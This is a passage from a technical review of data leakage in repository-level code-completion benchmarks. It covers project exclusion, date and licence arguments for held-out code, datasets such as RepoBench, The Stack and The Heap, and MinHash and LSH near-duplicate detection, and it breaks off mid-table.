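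In *CoCoMIC*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected 60,891 projects from the Python Package Index, the main public directory of Python packages, and split them into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They kept a project in the test set only if no training project used it as a dependency. After further filtering, they had 6,888 completion tasks, each requiring code from another file in the same project.

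The rule applies only to libraries used as test projects. A test project may still use NumPy, since a completion tool should know common libraries. The leak is also limited to the parts of a library that its users call, because their code reveals names, parameters and typical combinations but seldom function bodies or internal helpers. A builder could therefore keep a popular library in the test set and test completion only on its internal code, although the model would still have an advantage wherever that code calls public functions.

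Excluding every library with users in the training data leaves a test set of mostly applications and little-used packages. Such a test set meets the fourth condition less well if the score should predict performance for library authors. With a training set as large as The Stack, hardly any well-known library would remain. The rule also requires knowing which projects use each library, and declared dependencies don't identify projects that contain a vendored copy.

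Ding and colleagues could apply the rule only to their own training. They started from CodeGen, which had already been trained on a large amount of public Python code, and fine-tuned it on their own collection. NumPy and many of the test projects may have been in CodeGen's original data. Their comparison between versions of the model is still informative because every version had the same original training, but the absolute scores may be too high.

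### MHRC-Bench and CWM

Exclusion is particularly hard in fields with little public code. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *MHRC-Bench*, a completion benchmark for languages that describe computer chips. They collected 47,200 files from 583 repositories, but only 48 of those repositories used Chisel, one of the languages. No repository contributes to both their training set and their test set. Before splitting the data, they removed exact copies of repositories and deleted files in folders with typical names for third-party code.

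They then checked for remaining overlap. For each task, they joined the code before the gap, the hidden answer and the code after the gap into one string. They standardised line endings and, optionally, spacing, then hashed the string. They discarded any test example whose hash matched that of a training example.

The joined string is the same wherever the gap falls, so this check catches a file that occurs on both sides with different gaps. It also works across repositories, so it finds unchanged files that someone vendored under an unusual folder name. But any edit to the file itself changes the hash. If a test project copied a memory controller from a training project and changed the year in the copyright notice, the check would miss it, along with later versions of the file, copies with a renamed signal, and a passage pasted into a longer file. The search for exact repository copies would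 also miss a fork with a few changes. The hash check would then remove the fork's unchanged files but keep the slightly edited ones, which are the near-duplicates that the second condition rules out.

This matters for the paper's main result, that small models fine-tuned on the training set can outperform much larger general ones. On Verilog and SystemVerilog, when models were given the code on both sides of the gap, fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's exact-match score from 22.4% to 41.9%, while GPT-5 scored 34.4%. Near-copies of test files in the training set would help only the fine-tuned model. But GPT-5 may have been trained on the test repositories, which Zou and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out for closed models. These effects would bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either. Rerunning the comparison without the test files that have near-copies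 in the training set would show how large the first effect is.

An exclusion also covers only the benchmark it was made for. When Zou and colleagues tested their model on RTL-Repo, an older benchmark for chip code, they found 11 of the benchmark's repositories in their training set and had to remove them.

Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) used a more tolerant content check in *CWM*. CWM is an open 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on records of agents working in real repositories. The team planned to test it on SWE-bench, where a model has to fix reported bugs in well-known Python projects, so they excluded all SWE-bench repositories and their forks when generating these records. For a later training stage, they removed every software environment built from a repository in SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks. They then compared each remaining training task with each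 test task and confirmed that the sets of changed lines had a Jaccard similarity below 0.2.

Unlike a hash of the full text, this comparison can find a bug fix that someone copied into another project with small edits. But it covers only the changed lines, so a project could contain most of a test repository's code and still pass. Excluding the test repositories first makes this less likely by removing their own code, and the comparison then looks for their fixes in other projects.

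But both steps apply only to the later stages. CWM first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general data, about 30% of it code, and *CWM* describes no exclusion of SWE-bench repositories from that data. The model may well have trained on older snapshots of these projects. Meta's procedure supports the claim that CWM was not trained as an agent on the test projects, which is a narrower claim than the first condition requires.

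### When the model is supposed to know the project

Many programmers use completion tools in projects that were in the model's training data. A commercial model has probably been trained on last year's version of any popular open-source project, and a company can fine-tune a model on its own code. Testing only on projects excluded from training measures performance in a situation these users are never in. Allamanis notes that a tool trained on the codebase it serves must still predict code that the programmer has not written yet.

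LeClair and McMillan make a similar exception to their own advice. A tool inside a code editor has access to the current project and would benefit from training on it, but the training data should include only earlier revisions. If a programmer asks for help at revision 75 of a project that eventually has 100, a realistic experiment trains on revisions 1 to 74 and leaves out the later ones, which did not exist when the programmer asked.

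In *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of dividing the data. A mixed-project evaluation splits examples at random, regardless of project and date. A cross-project evaluation keeps the test projects out of training. A time-segmented evaluation trains on older code and tests on newer code, usually from the same projects. Of the 18 earlier papers they reviewed, 15 used mixed-project evaluation, four used cross-project evaluation and none used time-segmented evaluation.

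Nie and colleagues took functions from popular Java projects and trained models to write comments or to name functions. They trained the time-segmented models on code from before 2019 and tested them on code from 2020. All training sets were the same size. For each pair of methods, they used test examples that were valid under both, so the difference in scores comes from the training data alone.

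| Model and task | Mixed-project | Cross-project | Cross-project | Time-segmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, comments (BLEU) | 58.1 | 14.1 | 14.3 | 56.1 |
| Code2Vec, function names (F1) | 57.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 53.9 |
| Code2Seq, function names (F1) | 46.5 | 33.0 | 28.8 | 40.6 |

The first two columns of scores use one set of test examples and the last two use another. F1 is high only if a predicted name contains most of the words in the real name and few others.

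Training on the same projects used for testing made a large difference, even when the training code was older than the test code, and it changed which model looked better. Code2Vec picks a name from those in its training data, which works well in a familiar project. Code2Seq builds names from parts of words and did better on new projects. A team choosing a tool for unfamiliar code would pick the wrong one if it relied on a test whose projects also appeared in the training data.

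The gap is much larger than the one LeClair and McMillan found, perhaps because Nie and colleagues used fewer, larger projects in which comments repeat. The Transformer reproduced 41.1% of comments word for word in the mixed-project test and 1.7% in the cross-project test. Nie and colleagues had already removed exact duplicates, and they report that also removing near-duplicates did not affect their main findings.

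These models were small, each trained on about 51,000 examples, and described code instead of completing it. The gap is probably smaller for repository-level completion because the prompt can include the project's names and helper functions. Still, Nie and colleagues reasonably say that cross-project scores may underestimate how useful a tool is in daily work.

The choice therefore depends on what the score is meant to show. A company whose code has never left its own network needs a cross-project score, unless it plans to fine-tune the model on that code. The maintainers of a public project learn more from a time-segmented score, but it measures only how well the model completes new code in projects it was trained on, so it is not evidence about unseen repositories. Nie and colleagues also suggest combining the two by training on older code from some projects and testing on newer code from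 others. All of these designs still require a check for copies, even when the code is ordered by date, because a developer can paste old code into a new file.

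## Using dates and licences when training data is secret

When model developers keep their training data secret, benchmark builders have to argue indirectly that their test code was not in it. They choose repositories that seem too new for the model to have trained on, or repositories whose licences give developers a reason to leave them out. Both arguments are easy to make without the developer's help, but their assumptions are false for much real code.

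### The date argument

*STALL+* (2024), a study of repository-level completion, makes a typical argument from dates. It tested three open models on CrossCodeEval, whose repositories date from 5 March to 15 June 2023. The models' training data came from before March 2023, so the repositories did not exist when the developers collected it. *STALL+* rightly claims only that using newer repositories can "mitigate" leakage.

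A repository created after a model's training cut-off cannot have been in the training data, provided that the creation date is correct and the cut-off covers all of the model's training. But a new repository can contain old files, and copies of those files may have been in the training data. The relevant date for a file is when its contents first became public anywhere.

Suppose a developer trains a model in k stages, and the newest material in each stage has the dates T₁ to Tₖ. For a test file x, let a(x) be the earliest date on which x or a near-copy of it was available to people who collect training data. The file is safe if

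a(x) > max(T₁, …, Tₖ).

A benchmark builder usually knows neither side of this inequality. The builder uses the repository's creation date in place of a(x), which may be years earlier, and a single published cut-off in place of the maximum, though that cut-off may cover only the first stage. Both substitutions make the test look safer than it is. For example, if someone creates a repository in January 2026 and copies in a parser from 2015, the creation date is 2026 but a(x) is 2015.

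### Creation dates, commit dates and file dates

Three kinds of date can stand in for a(x), and each can make old code look new.

| Date | What it records | How old code gets a new date |
|---|---|---|
| Repository creation | when the owner opened the repository on GitHub | someone uploads an existing project |
| Commit | when a programmer saved a change, by the clock of the programmer's computer | someone pastes in an old file and saves it |
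| File timestamp | when a file last changed, or when a tool packed it into an archive | someone edits one line, or downloads a fresh archive |

The dates for a single project can be far apart. *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code* (Popescu, 2025) lists Halo, a Java project whose repository was created in March 2018 and last changed in December 2023. If a model's training cut-off is in 2022, a builder who filters by creation date will reject all of Halo, including code from 2023 that the model cannot have trained on, while one who filters by latest change will accept all of it, including code from 2018. Commit dates are the most useful here because they separate lines added before the cut-off from those added afterwards.

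File timestamps are the least reliable. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* includes one for every file, with a warning that it is only as accurate as GitHub's metadata. The crawler downloaded each repository as an archive, and git normally gives every file in an archive the date of the commit the archive was made from. A file unchanged since 2016 may therefore have the date of the project's latest commit.

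The difference between creation and commit dates also affects what a cut-off means. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2024) reports collecting public repositories "created before November 2023". Read literally, this limits when the repositories were created but not when their code was written. If they were downloaded in January 2024, a project from 2019 would include commits from December 2023. These commits would not affect a test on new repositories, but they could spoil a time-segmented test, which uses new code from old projects.

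### RepoBench and the December 2023 subset

RepoBench was an early attempt to build a completion benchmark around the date argument. Its training part, meant for optional fine-tuning, contains 10,345 Python and 14,956 Java repositories from a collection of GitHub code that ends on 16 March 2022. For the test part, Liu and colleagues used GitHub's search interface to find repositories created between 9 February and 3 August 2023. They excluded forks and kept 1,075 Python and 594 Java repositories.

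They chose 9 February because they thought it was the latest cut-off of *The Stack*. But according to the dataset's changelog, it was the deadline for developers to opt out by asking BigCode to remove their code. The code itself was older (Hugging Face puts the first version's cut-off in 2022), so the mistake only made the test safer. Confusing the two dates the other way would make the test less safe, and a builder would not notice that mistake either.

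Leaving out forks removes only the copies that GitHub lists as forks, so version 1.1 of the benchmark added a comparison of file contents. According to *RepoBench v1.1 (Python)*, its code dates from 6 October to 31 December 2023, and its builders removed files that also occurred in The Stack v2. The Python part has 23,561 tasks.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this version in 2024 to test a new model. Its training data ran up to November 2023, which overlaps with the benchmark's first weeks, so Zhu and colleagues used only the tasks from December. They tested eight models with prompts of five lengths, from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. These are four of the results, as average rates of exact match:

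| Model | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 38.9% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 39.1% | 44.8% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 32.1% | 38.7% |
| Codestral 22B | 46.1% | 45.7% |

This was a careful choice for DeepSeek's own model because it left all of November as a margin, but two gaps remain. The benchmark's builders had removed copies found in The Stack v2, but DeepSeek trained on its own collection, which may contain other copies of the same files. Zhu and colleagues also gathered 94 billion tokens of code from GitHub in a separate process and don't say when.

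The comparison with other models is weaker. Mistral's Codestral had the best scores, and Zhu and colleagues attribute its lead over their model to its larger number of active parameters. They may be right, but they give no cut-off for Codestral, which came out in 2024, and Mistral could have trained it on the December repositories. A subset that starts after one model's cut-off is held out only for that model. To compare several models, the builder has to start after the latest of their cut-offs. If a developer does not publish a cut-off, the only safe starting point is that model's release date.

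### Cut-offs that cover only part of the training

A published cut-off usually refers to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, and often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and receives a score. Zhu and colleagues used about 20,000 code examples for fine-tuning and about 40,000 code and mathematics prompts for reinforcement learning, but did not give dates for either set. This does not affect their RepoBench results, because they tested the base model, before either stage. But they also relied on the pre-training cut-off when they tested the finished model on programming-contest problems from December 2023 onwards, and the undated data could have included some of those problems.

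A model can also change while its name stays the same. The newsletter *DeepSeek-V4-Flash Outshines Pro, The Biggest GitHub Crawl Yet* describes a 2026 update in which DeepSeek improved a model mostly by a new round of fine-tuning, without changing its architecture or size. DeepSeek did not disclose the training data or the cut-off date. Test results should therefore be reported with the exact model version and the date of the run, because the update's training data may include test items that the preview's did not.

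Even public training data changes between versions. In 2026, version 1.3 of *The Stack* dropped repositories whose owners had opted out before 29 July of that year, along with those of accounts that no longer exist on GitHub. A test repository missing from this version may still be in an earlier one that a model was trained on, so a benchmark builder has to check the version that the model's developers used.

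### What The Stack v3 does to older test sets

Every test set that relies on dates becomes less useful as developers collect newer data. For example, The Stack v3's crawl of GitHub ended on 7 August 2025, so it may include code from test sets that use only files published before then.

| Test set | Repositories created | Cut-off it was meant to follow |
|---|---|---|
| RepoBench | February to August 2023 | The Stack v1 |
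| CrossCodeEval | March to June 2023 | training data from before March 2023 |
| RepoBench v1.1 | October to December 2023 | The Stack v2 |
| DeepSeek's subset | December 2023 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, before November 2023 |

All four end at least 19 months before the new cut-off. They can still test the older models they were built for, but a model trained on The Stack v3 may have trained on most of their repositories. Licensing makes this more likely, because benchmark builders prefer to publish code under permissive licences such as MIT, which allow reuse with few conditions. The Stack v3 keeps code with permissive licences or no licence, so its licence filter would not remove these repositories.

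Some test repositories will be missing from the dataset because Hugging Face crawled forks only if they had at least five stars, skipped files over 5 MB, and kept only one file from each group of near-copies in the training subset. But if Hugging Face removed a test file and kept a near-copy from another project, a model trained on the subset has still processed almost the same code.

The date argument is unnecessary for models known to have trained on The Stack v3, because the dataset lists each repository's name, numeric ID and exact commit. The full version also gives the IDs of all repositories that contain a particular file. The recorded commit is a better starting point for a time-segmented test than the general cut-off, since anything added to the project after that commit was not in the snapshot.

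For a closed model, The Stack v3 is evidence only of what a crawler could collect by August 2025. If the model's developers began collecting data after that, it would be prudent to assume the model has seen public code from before that date, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

### AI-written code in new repositories

Newer repositories include the AI-written code mentioned earlier, which can distort a benchmark built from them even if every file is newer than every cut-off.

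A model that has memorised a function may write it into a new project, where the old code gets a new commit date. *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that 81% of StarCoder's 100 top-ranked outputs were copies of code on GitHub. This figure covers only the top of a ranking, so it is not a typical rate, but it shows that models can reproduce existing code. A search for near-copies can catch such functions if the benchmark builder has a large collection of older code to compare them with.

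The other problem remains even if the code is original. When a model wrote the hidden line, the reference answer is in that model's preferred wording. The same model, or a later one from the same developer, is more likely to match it exactly than a competitor whose answer is just as good. In an invented example, models A and B both complete 40% of human-written lines exactly, but on lines that A wrote, A gets 70% and B gets 50%. If A wrote 30% of the test lines and people wrote the rest, A scores 49% overall and B scores 43%, although they are equally good at completing human-written lines. Comparing the test set with the training data would not reveal the problem, because nothing has leaked from one to the other.

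Unit tests reduce this bias because they accept other correct wordings, although the model may still continue code in its own style more easily. Builders can also leave out commits that name an AI assistant as co-author, but many programmers do not record its use. Using only code from before AI assistants became common would remove the bias, but most models could have been trained on code that old, so its date would no longer show that it is held out.

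New repositories also differ from old ones in subject. *Class-Level Code Generation from Natural Language Using Iterative, Tool-Enhanced Reasoning over Repository* (2024) describes a search for the most popular Python repositories created after September 2021, the training cut-off of the models it tested. Many of those that mentioned the testing tool pytest were built on language models and seemed to need a paid account to run their tests. Keyword filters removed these too, leaving three repositories. A date filter can therefore make a test set small and unusual, which matters if the score is meant to predict performance on ordinary code.

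For older projects, the same study renamed functions and variables instead. This makes it harder for a model to recall the text word for word, but the renamed code is still a near-duplicate of the original.

### The licence argument

Licences offer a way to use older code. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a derived work to share it on the same terms. A company that sells a coding assistant may exclude such code from the training data for fear that the model will reproduce it in customers' products. If it does, a benchmark builder can test the model on copyleft projects of any age.

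This works only if developers want to exclude copyleft code and can recognise it, and if projects with other licences contain no copies of it.

Many developers have not tried to exclude copyleft code. Katzy and colleagues reviewed six surveys of language models from 2023 and found 53 models trained on whole code files. They classed 23 of them as trained on permissively licensed code and 30 as not. For 17 models, the developers used their own datasets, which they neither named nor released. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) examined a smaller group and found that only the developers of InCoder had tried to avoid copyleft code. It could not establish what Codex, the first model behind GitHub Copilot, was trained on.

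These models are old, and Katzy and colleagues report a growing interest in permissively licensed data, but that interest is not universal. Zhu and colleagues list the filters they applied to DeepSeek's code, such as limits on line length and a minimum share of letters, and none concerns licences. The incentive to filter by licence is also uncertain. TechTarget notes that it remains unclear when generative AI might violate an open-source licence, and a company that expects to win in court has less reason to filter.

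Direct evidence about closed models also comes from *CodeIPPrompt*, a 2023 platform that prompts models with parts of licensed programs and measures how closely they reproduce the rest. It found apparent violations in every model it tested, including commercial products. It attributes them to the large share of training code under restrictive licences, and reports that developers had included some of this code on purpose.

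### Why licence filters miss copyleft code

Developers who do filter by licence often lack reliable licence information. Popescu points out that the public record of GitHub activity behind The Stack v2 had no licence information for 96.93% of repositories. BigCode used a tool to detect the missing licences, and kept code for which the tool found none. GPL code can therefore enter the collection as unlicensed if the tool misses the licence notice.

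The Stack v3 uses a similar method. Its detector scans files with names such as `LICENSE`, `COPYING` or `README` and applies the result to the other files in the same folder and its subfolders. If a project has its GPL notice only at the top of each source file, this method would probably classify the code as unlicensed and keep it. Such notices were common in the first version of The Stack, where Katzy and colleagues found about 2.1 million files whose opening comment named a strong copyleft licence.

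The definition of copyleft also varies. *The Stack* originally accepted three weak copyleft licences, the MPL, EPL and LGPL, which mainly require people to share their changes to the licensed code itself, but version 1.1 dropped them. The training data of a model trained on version 1.0 could therefore include an MPL project that a benchmark builder considers safe to use because it is copyleft.

Even perfect detection would not solve the problem of copies. Katzy and colleagues collected up to 10,000 repositories per language under the GPL or its network version, the AGPL, and looked for exact copies of the repositories' files in six open training sets.

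| Training set | Aimed at permissive code only | Files | Share with an exact copy in a copyleft repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | yes | 262.7 million | 6.14% |
| RedPajama | yes | 28.8 million | 5.49% |
| The Pile | no | 18.0 million | 22.80% |
| CodeParrot | no | 18.7 million | 14.34% |
| GitHub-Code | no | 115.1 million | 4.81% |
| CodeClippy | no | 71.1 million | 11.24% |

An exact copy does not prove that anyone broke a licence, because a GPL project may lawfully include a file from an MIT project. This is a serious limitation for a legal study but not for a benchmark builder, since a copy leaks the answer whichever project had it first. The shares are lower bounds, because the comparison misses copies that differ by even one space, and the copyleft sample was limited.

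A builder needs the reverse figure, which is the share of copyleft files that have a copy in the training data. For his thesis, Popescu downloaded 7.8 million Java files from popular projects under the GPL and AGPL. Removing generated files and exact copies within the collection left about 3.03 million. About 0.9 million of these had an exact copy in The Stack v2, which was supposed to exclude copyleft code, and another 0.8 million had a near-copy. Together that is 56% of the files. Popescu tuned the search to catch as many near-copies as possible, so some of them will be false alarms, but the exact copies alone make up 30%. The licence filter did keep out the 44% of files with no match, so a copyleft licence makes a file less likely to be in such a dataset, but it cannot replace a search for copies.

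### The Heap

In *The Heap*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2025) collected copyleft code and then compared it with open training sets, so that other researchers would not have to repeat the work. They cite a finding that only 10% of studies using language models check their data against the training data.

The Heap covers 57 programming languages, from Python and Java to COBOL and the proof language Coq. It draws on 733,663 repositories created between January 2008 and August 2024, taking the most-starred first, up to 50,000 per language. Their 17 licences range from weak copyleft to those that also apply when someone runs the software over a network. Katzy and colleagues first removed files with fewer than ten words or more than 10 MB, which left 96.99 million. They then removed exact copies within the collection, which left 32.67 million. This second step kept 70% of the Python files,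 23% of the JavaScript files and only 2% of the R files.

They compared the remaining files with five open datasets: RedPajama, GitHub-Code, CodeParrot and the first two versions of The Stack. Before each comparison, they stripped out comments and spacing so that deleting a licence notice would not hide a copy. They used hashes to find exact copies and an approximate search to find files with a Jaccard similarity above 0.7.

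The Heap keeps the matching files and labels them. Each file has two true-or-false columns for each of the five datasets, one for exact copies and one for near-copies. In the paper's sample entry, `kernel.lisp`, a file from a GPL project, is marked as having no copy in The Stack v1 but both kinds in The Stack v2. A researcher can therefore use it to test a model trained on v1 but not one trained on v2. Deleting every file with any match would have left less material for everyone. The drawback is that researchers must filter the files themselves, using the columns for the datasets their model was trained on. The Heap is not free of leakage as downloaded, although its subtitle calls it "contamination-free".

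The columns also leave out The Pile and CodeClippy, because their language labels are lost or wrong and the comment remover depends on those labels. In the earlier licence study, The Pile had by far the highest share of copyleft matches, and 12 of the surveyed models had been trained on it. The comparison also works on whole files, so it doesn't mark a function that someone pasted into an otherwise different file. Minkov's lookups in The Stack v2, described earlier, suggest that this happens.

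The paper's December 2025 edition does not include The Stack v3, which came out later. Katzy and colleagues plan to add new datasets as they appear. Until then, a researcher whose model trained on The Stack v3 has to check The Heap against it separately, because all of The Heap's repositories are older than the crawl and could be in it.

None of The Heap's columns applies to a closed model. A file without any match is absent from these five datasets, but in two or three of them a licence filter may have kept it out. A developer without such a filter could have taken the same file straight from GitHub. The Heap therefore offers strong evidence that a file was not in the training data of models trained on the datasets it was checked against, but little more than the licence argument for other models.

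Katzy and colleagues also hope that the licences will deter developers from training on The Heap itself, and that tests for training membership will soon expose those who do. Such tests are less accurate without access to a model's internal states, which is when they are most needed. The earlier study describes a method called BUZZER that recognised training code with about 90% accuracy with this access, but only about 60% without it.

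### Private test sets

A benchmark builder who controls access to the test code does not have to guess what model developers collected. A company, for example, can build tasks from code that has never left its network. That code is also likely to resemble the code its programmers will complete.

Private code may still contain code that a model was trained on. A company's repository may include vendored open-source libraries, and its programmers may have pasted in public code or accepted suggestions that a model had memorised. The builder still has to search for copies, but can do so against a public collection such as The Stack v3 without showing the private code to anyone.

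Testing a closed model also means sending code to its developer. Each prompt leaves out its own answer, but if the benchmark has several gaps in one file, the prompt for one gap contains the answers to the others, and a full run can reveal the whole file. The account's terms determine whether the developer may train on this code. Meeus and colleagues cite a TechCrunch report from August 2025 that Anthropic's users had to opt out or share their data for training. Before the first run, a builder needs terms that rule out training, and should use only one gap per file if the test set is to last.

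The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the result, because they cannot look for faulty tasks, check whether the prompts contain the answers or repeat the run with another model. A builder can publish hashes of the tasks in advance so that people can later verify that nobody changed them, but the hashes do not show whether the tasks were any good.

### Refreshed test sets

A refreshed test set stays public and replaces its tasks with newer ones. Liu and colleagues presented RepoBench as a live benchmark that they would keep up to date, and they did refresh it in version 1.1. But that version ends in December 2023, and Wu and colleagues were still citing it in October 2026. Keeping a benchmark current takes repeated work, and without updates it becomes an ordinary old test set. Wu and colleagues also cite *RustEvo²* (2025), whose subtitle describes it as an evolving benchmark, for code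 that uses changing interfaces in Rust.

Live experiments on users, like those at GitHub Copilot, are the most thorough way to refresh a benchmark. The programmer is writing the code during the test, so the finished line cannot have been in the training data unless they are retyping something older. Only a company with many users can run such a test, and outsiders cannot repeat it.

Refreshing a benchmark makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 40% on one edition and its successor scores 44% on the next, the second model may be better or the new tasks may be easier. To find out, the builder has to run both models on the same edition, which becomes impossible once a company withdraws the older model. Scores on a single edition can also be hard to compare if papers use different subsets of it. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* reports results on RepoBench v1.1 without DeepSeek's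 restriction to December, so its StarCoder2 scores are not comparable with the scores in DeepSeek's paper.

A builder can limit the damage by freezing and numbering each edition, recording the commit each task comes from, and running a few open models on every edition to measure changes in difficulty. Open models suit this because their weights remain usable once downloaded, even if the publisher withdraws them. They will still need replacing eventually, since an edition is held out only for models older than its code. Storing the test files also matters, because owners delete repositories, and a benchmark kept only as a list of links would change as its tasks disappeared.

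## Detecting near-duplicates at scale

To check the second condition, a benchmark builder has to compare every test file with every training file. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) compared about 109,000 items from 83 software-engineering benchmarks with the same-language files in StarCoder's training data, a total of 1.7 trillion pairs. Looking for near-copies within a training set takes even more comparisons. Allamanis compared 112,000 files with one another in five hours on a 16-core machine. At that speed, comparing the 317 million permissively licensed files in the first release of The Stack would take about 4,600 years.

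Practical tools work in stages: they remove unimportant differences, match identical files, run a quick approximate search for pairs that may be similar, and sometimes examine those pairs more closely. This last step can improve precision (the share of matches that are real near-copies) but not recall (the share of real near-copies found), because it cannot recover near-copies that earlier stages missed.

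### Normalisation and exact hashes

Normalisation removes differences that the builder considers unimportant. For The Heap, Katzy and colleagues stripped comments using a text pattern for each language. In Python, `#` starts a comment, but a crude pattern may also match the `#` in a colour code such as `"#ff0000"` and delete the rest of the line. This rarely hides a copy, because the pattern damages both files in the same way. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* explains that BigCode ignored all whitespace when it searched StarCoder2's training data for benchmark solutions, to catch more copies than its filter for the first StarCoder had. The pipeline in *UltraData-Code* (2026), which prepares a recent training set, also converts text to lower case and removes accents.

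A program can also replace every name with a placeholder. The `average` function then looks the same whether its list is called `values` or `prices`. But `total = sum(values)` and `size = len(rows)` also become identical, although they do different things. Numbering the placeholders in order of appearance preserves more of the structure by showing which names recur. None of the published pipelines compared below normalises names.

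After normalisation, the program hashes each file and looks up the result in a table of known hashes. The time this takes grows with the number of files rather than the number of pairs, and it removes most files from later comparisons. BigCode's crawl for *The Stack* collected 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were distinct. Exact hashes still miss near-copies, which need another method.

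### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

A shingle is a run of n consecutive words or characters. A program can represent a file as the set of all its shingles and compare two such sets, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The choice of n matters a lot. The figures below compare the completed `average` function with a copy that names the list `prices`. The word counts ignore punctuation, and the last row also ignores spacing.

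| Shingle | Shared | In either version | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 | 11 | 0.82 |
| 2 words | 7 | 19 | 0.37 |
| 5 words | 0 | 20 | 0.00 |
| 7 characters | 41 | 93 | 0.44 |

The function has 14 words, and `values` occurs so often that every run of five words includes it. Renaming that variable therefore reduces the similarity to zero, although any programmer would recognise the copy.

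Long files with scattered edits are easier to detect. Each isolated one-word edit replaces five shingles, so a file with n distinct five-word shingles and m such edits has a similarity of about (n − 5m)/(n + 5m) to the original. With 400 shingles, 14 edits give 0.70 and 15 give 0.68. A threshold of 0.7 therefore allows about one edited word in 28. Renaming a variable throughout a file can easily change more words than that.

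Single-word shingles tolerate more edits than longer ones but ignore word order. Two unrelated programs that use the same library may look like copies because they share much of their vocabulary. Mou (2023), who worked on BigCode's pipeline, reports in *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* that single-word shingles produced many false matches and five-word shingles far fewer.

### Estimating similarity with MinHash

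MinHash replaces each file's set of shingles with a signature, a short list of k numbers. A hash function assigns every shingle a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle. The program keeps only the smallest number assigned to the file's shingles, then repeats this with k − 1 other hash functions.

To see why this works, take all the shingles that occur in either of two files. Under any one hash function, each of them is equally likely to have the smallest number. If the winner occurs in both files, both have the same minimum. If it occurs in only one, their minimums differ. The probability of equal minimums is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the number in the union, which is the Jaccard similarity. (*Learning to Hash for Indexing Big Data* (2015), a survey, notes the same property.) The share of the k positions at which two signatures agree is an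 estimate of J, with a standard error of

√(J(1 − J)/k).

For a pair of files with a true similarity of 0.7, the standard error of the estimate is 0.041 with a signature of 128 numbers and 0.029 with 256. With 256 numbers, about 95% of estimates fall between 0.64 and 0.76. A pair whose true similarity is near the threshold can therefore fall on either side of it by chance.

Mou works through an example with the sentences "Deduplication is so much fun!" and "Deduplication is so much fun and easy!" The second contains all three of the first's three-word shingles plus two more, so J is 0.6. Their five-number signatures match in four places, giving an estimate of 0.8. With only five numbers, the standard error is 0.22, so an error of 0.2 is not unusual.

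### Finding candidates with banding

Signatures make each comparison faster, but there are still too many pairs to compare. Locality-sensitive hashing, or LSH, finds likely matches without comparing every pair. It divides each signature into b bands of r numbers, called rows, and puts files in the same bucket if all r numbers in a band agree. Two files that share a bucket for at least one band become a candidate pair. In Mou's example, with two bands of two rows, the sentences agree on both rows of the first band, so they become a candidate pair.

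For two files with similarity s, the r numbers of one band all agree with probability sʳ. The chance that no band agrees is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so the search finds the pair with probability

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

More rows make each band harder to match, while more bands give two documents more chances to match. The table below applies the formula to four settings. The last two come from *UltraData-Code* and from Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), who cleaned collections of web text and news in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*.

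| True similarity | 25 bands of 10 | 50 bands of 5 | 17 bands of 15 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | under 0.1% | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 80% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 99.99% | 8% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 94% | over 99.99% | 46% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 99.6% | over 99.99% | 79% | over 99.99% |

With 25 bands of 10 rows, the search misses about half of all pairs at a similarity of 0.7. With 50 bands of 5 rows, it finds almost all of them but also selects many pairs that are much less similar. Out of a billion pairs with a similarity of 0.3, the first setting would select about 150,000 and the second about 115 million. Both settings use 250 numbers per signature, so a builder with 256-number signatures can switch between them without recomputing the signatures.

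Lee and colleagues aimed to find pairs with similarity above 0.8, and using 9,000 hash values per document gives them a sharp cutoff just below that. The *UltraData-Code* setting finds only 8% of pairs with similarity 0.7, and even fewer for file types where the pipeline requires two or three shared bands instead of one.

The buckets of a conventional index need so much disk storage for very large collections that *LSHBloom* (2024) proposes a different index. A leakage check can avoid most of this storage by indexing only the test files, which are few, and reading the training data once.

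### Why a leakage filter should favour recall

Missing a duplicate pair or deleting a file by mistake does little harm to a training set, because one file more or less among billions hardly matters. Mou reports that BigCode's models did best when the team treated every candidate pair as a duplicate without checking it, and that the team could tolerate the false matches. This is good evidence about training, but errors have different consequences in a leakage filter.

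As with repository families, a false match removes one candidate, while a missed copy stays in the test set. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 candidate test files each have one near-copy in the training data, all with a similarity of 0.7. A search with 25 bands of 10 rows misses about 490 of them, which then make up 5% of the test set. A search with 50 bands of 5 rows probably misses none. Even if it wrongly rejected 900 of the 9,000 clean files, 8,100 would remain.

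False matches still need some control because each test file is compared with the whole training set. With several billion training files, one false match per billion comparisons would be enough to reject most of the test set. Searching broadly and then computing the exact Jaccard similarity of the candidates removes pairs below the threshold without reducing recall above it.

The builder should also check what the filter rejects. False matches mostly affect files full of common patterns, such as web forms or test scaffolding. If the filter removes too many of these, the remaining projects contain unusually large amounts of original code, which weakens the fourth condition.

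### Published settings

The table below compares several published searches. All except Allamanis's used MinHash and LSH. "Check" means comparing candidate pairs after the approximate search.

| Search | Compared units | Shingles | Threshold | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
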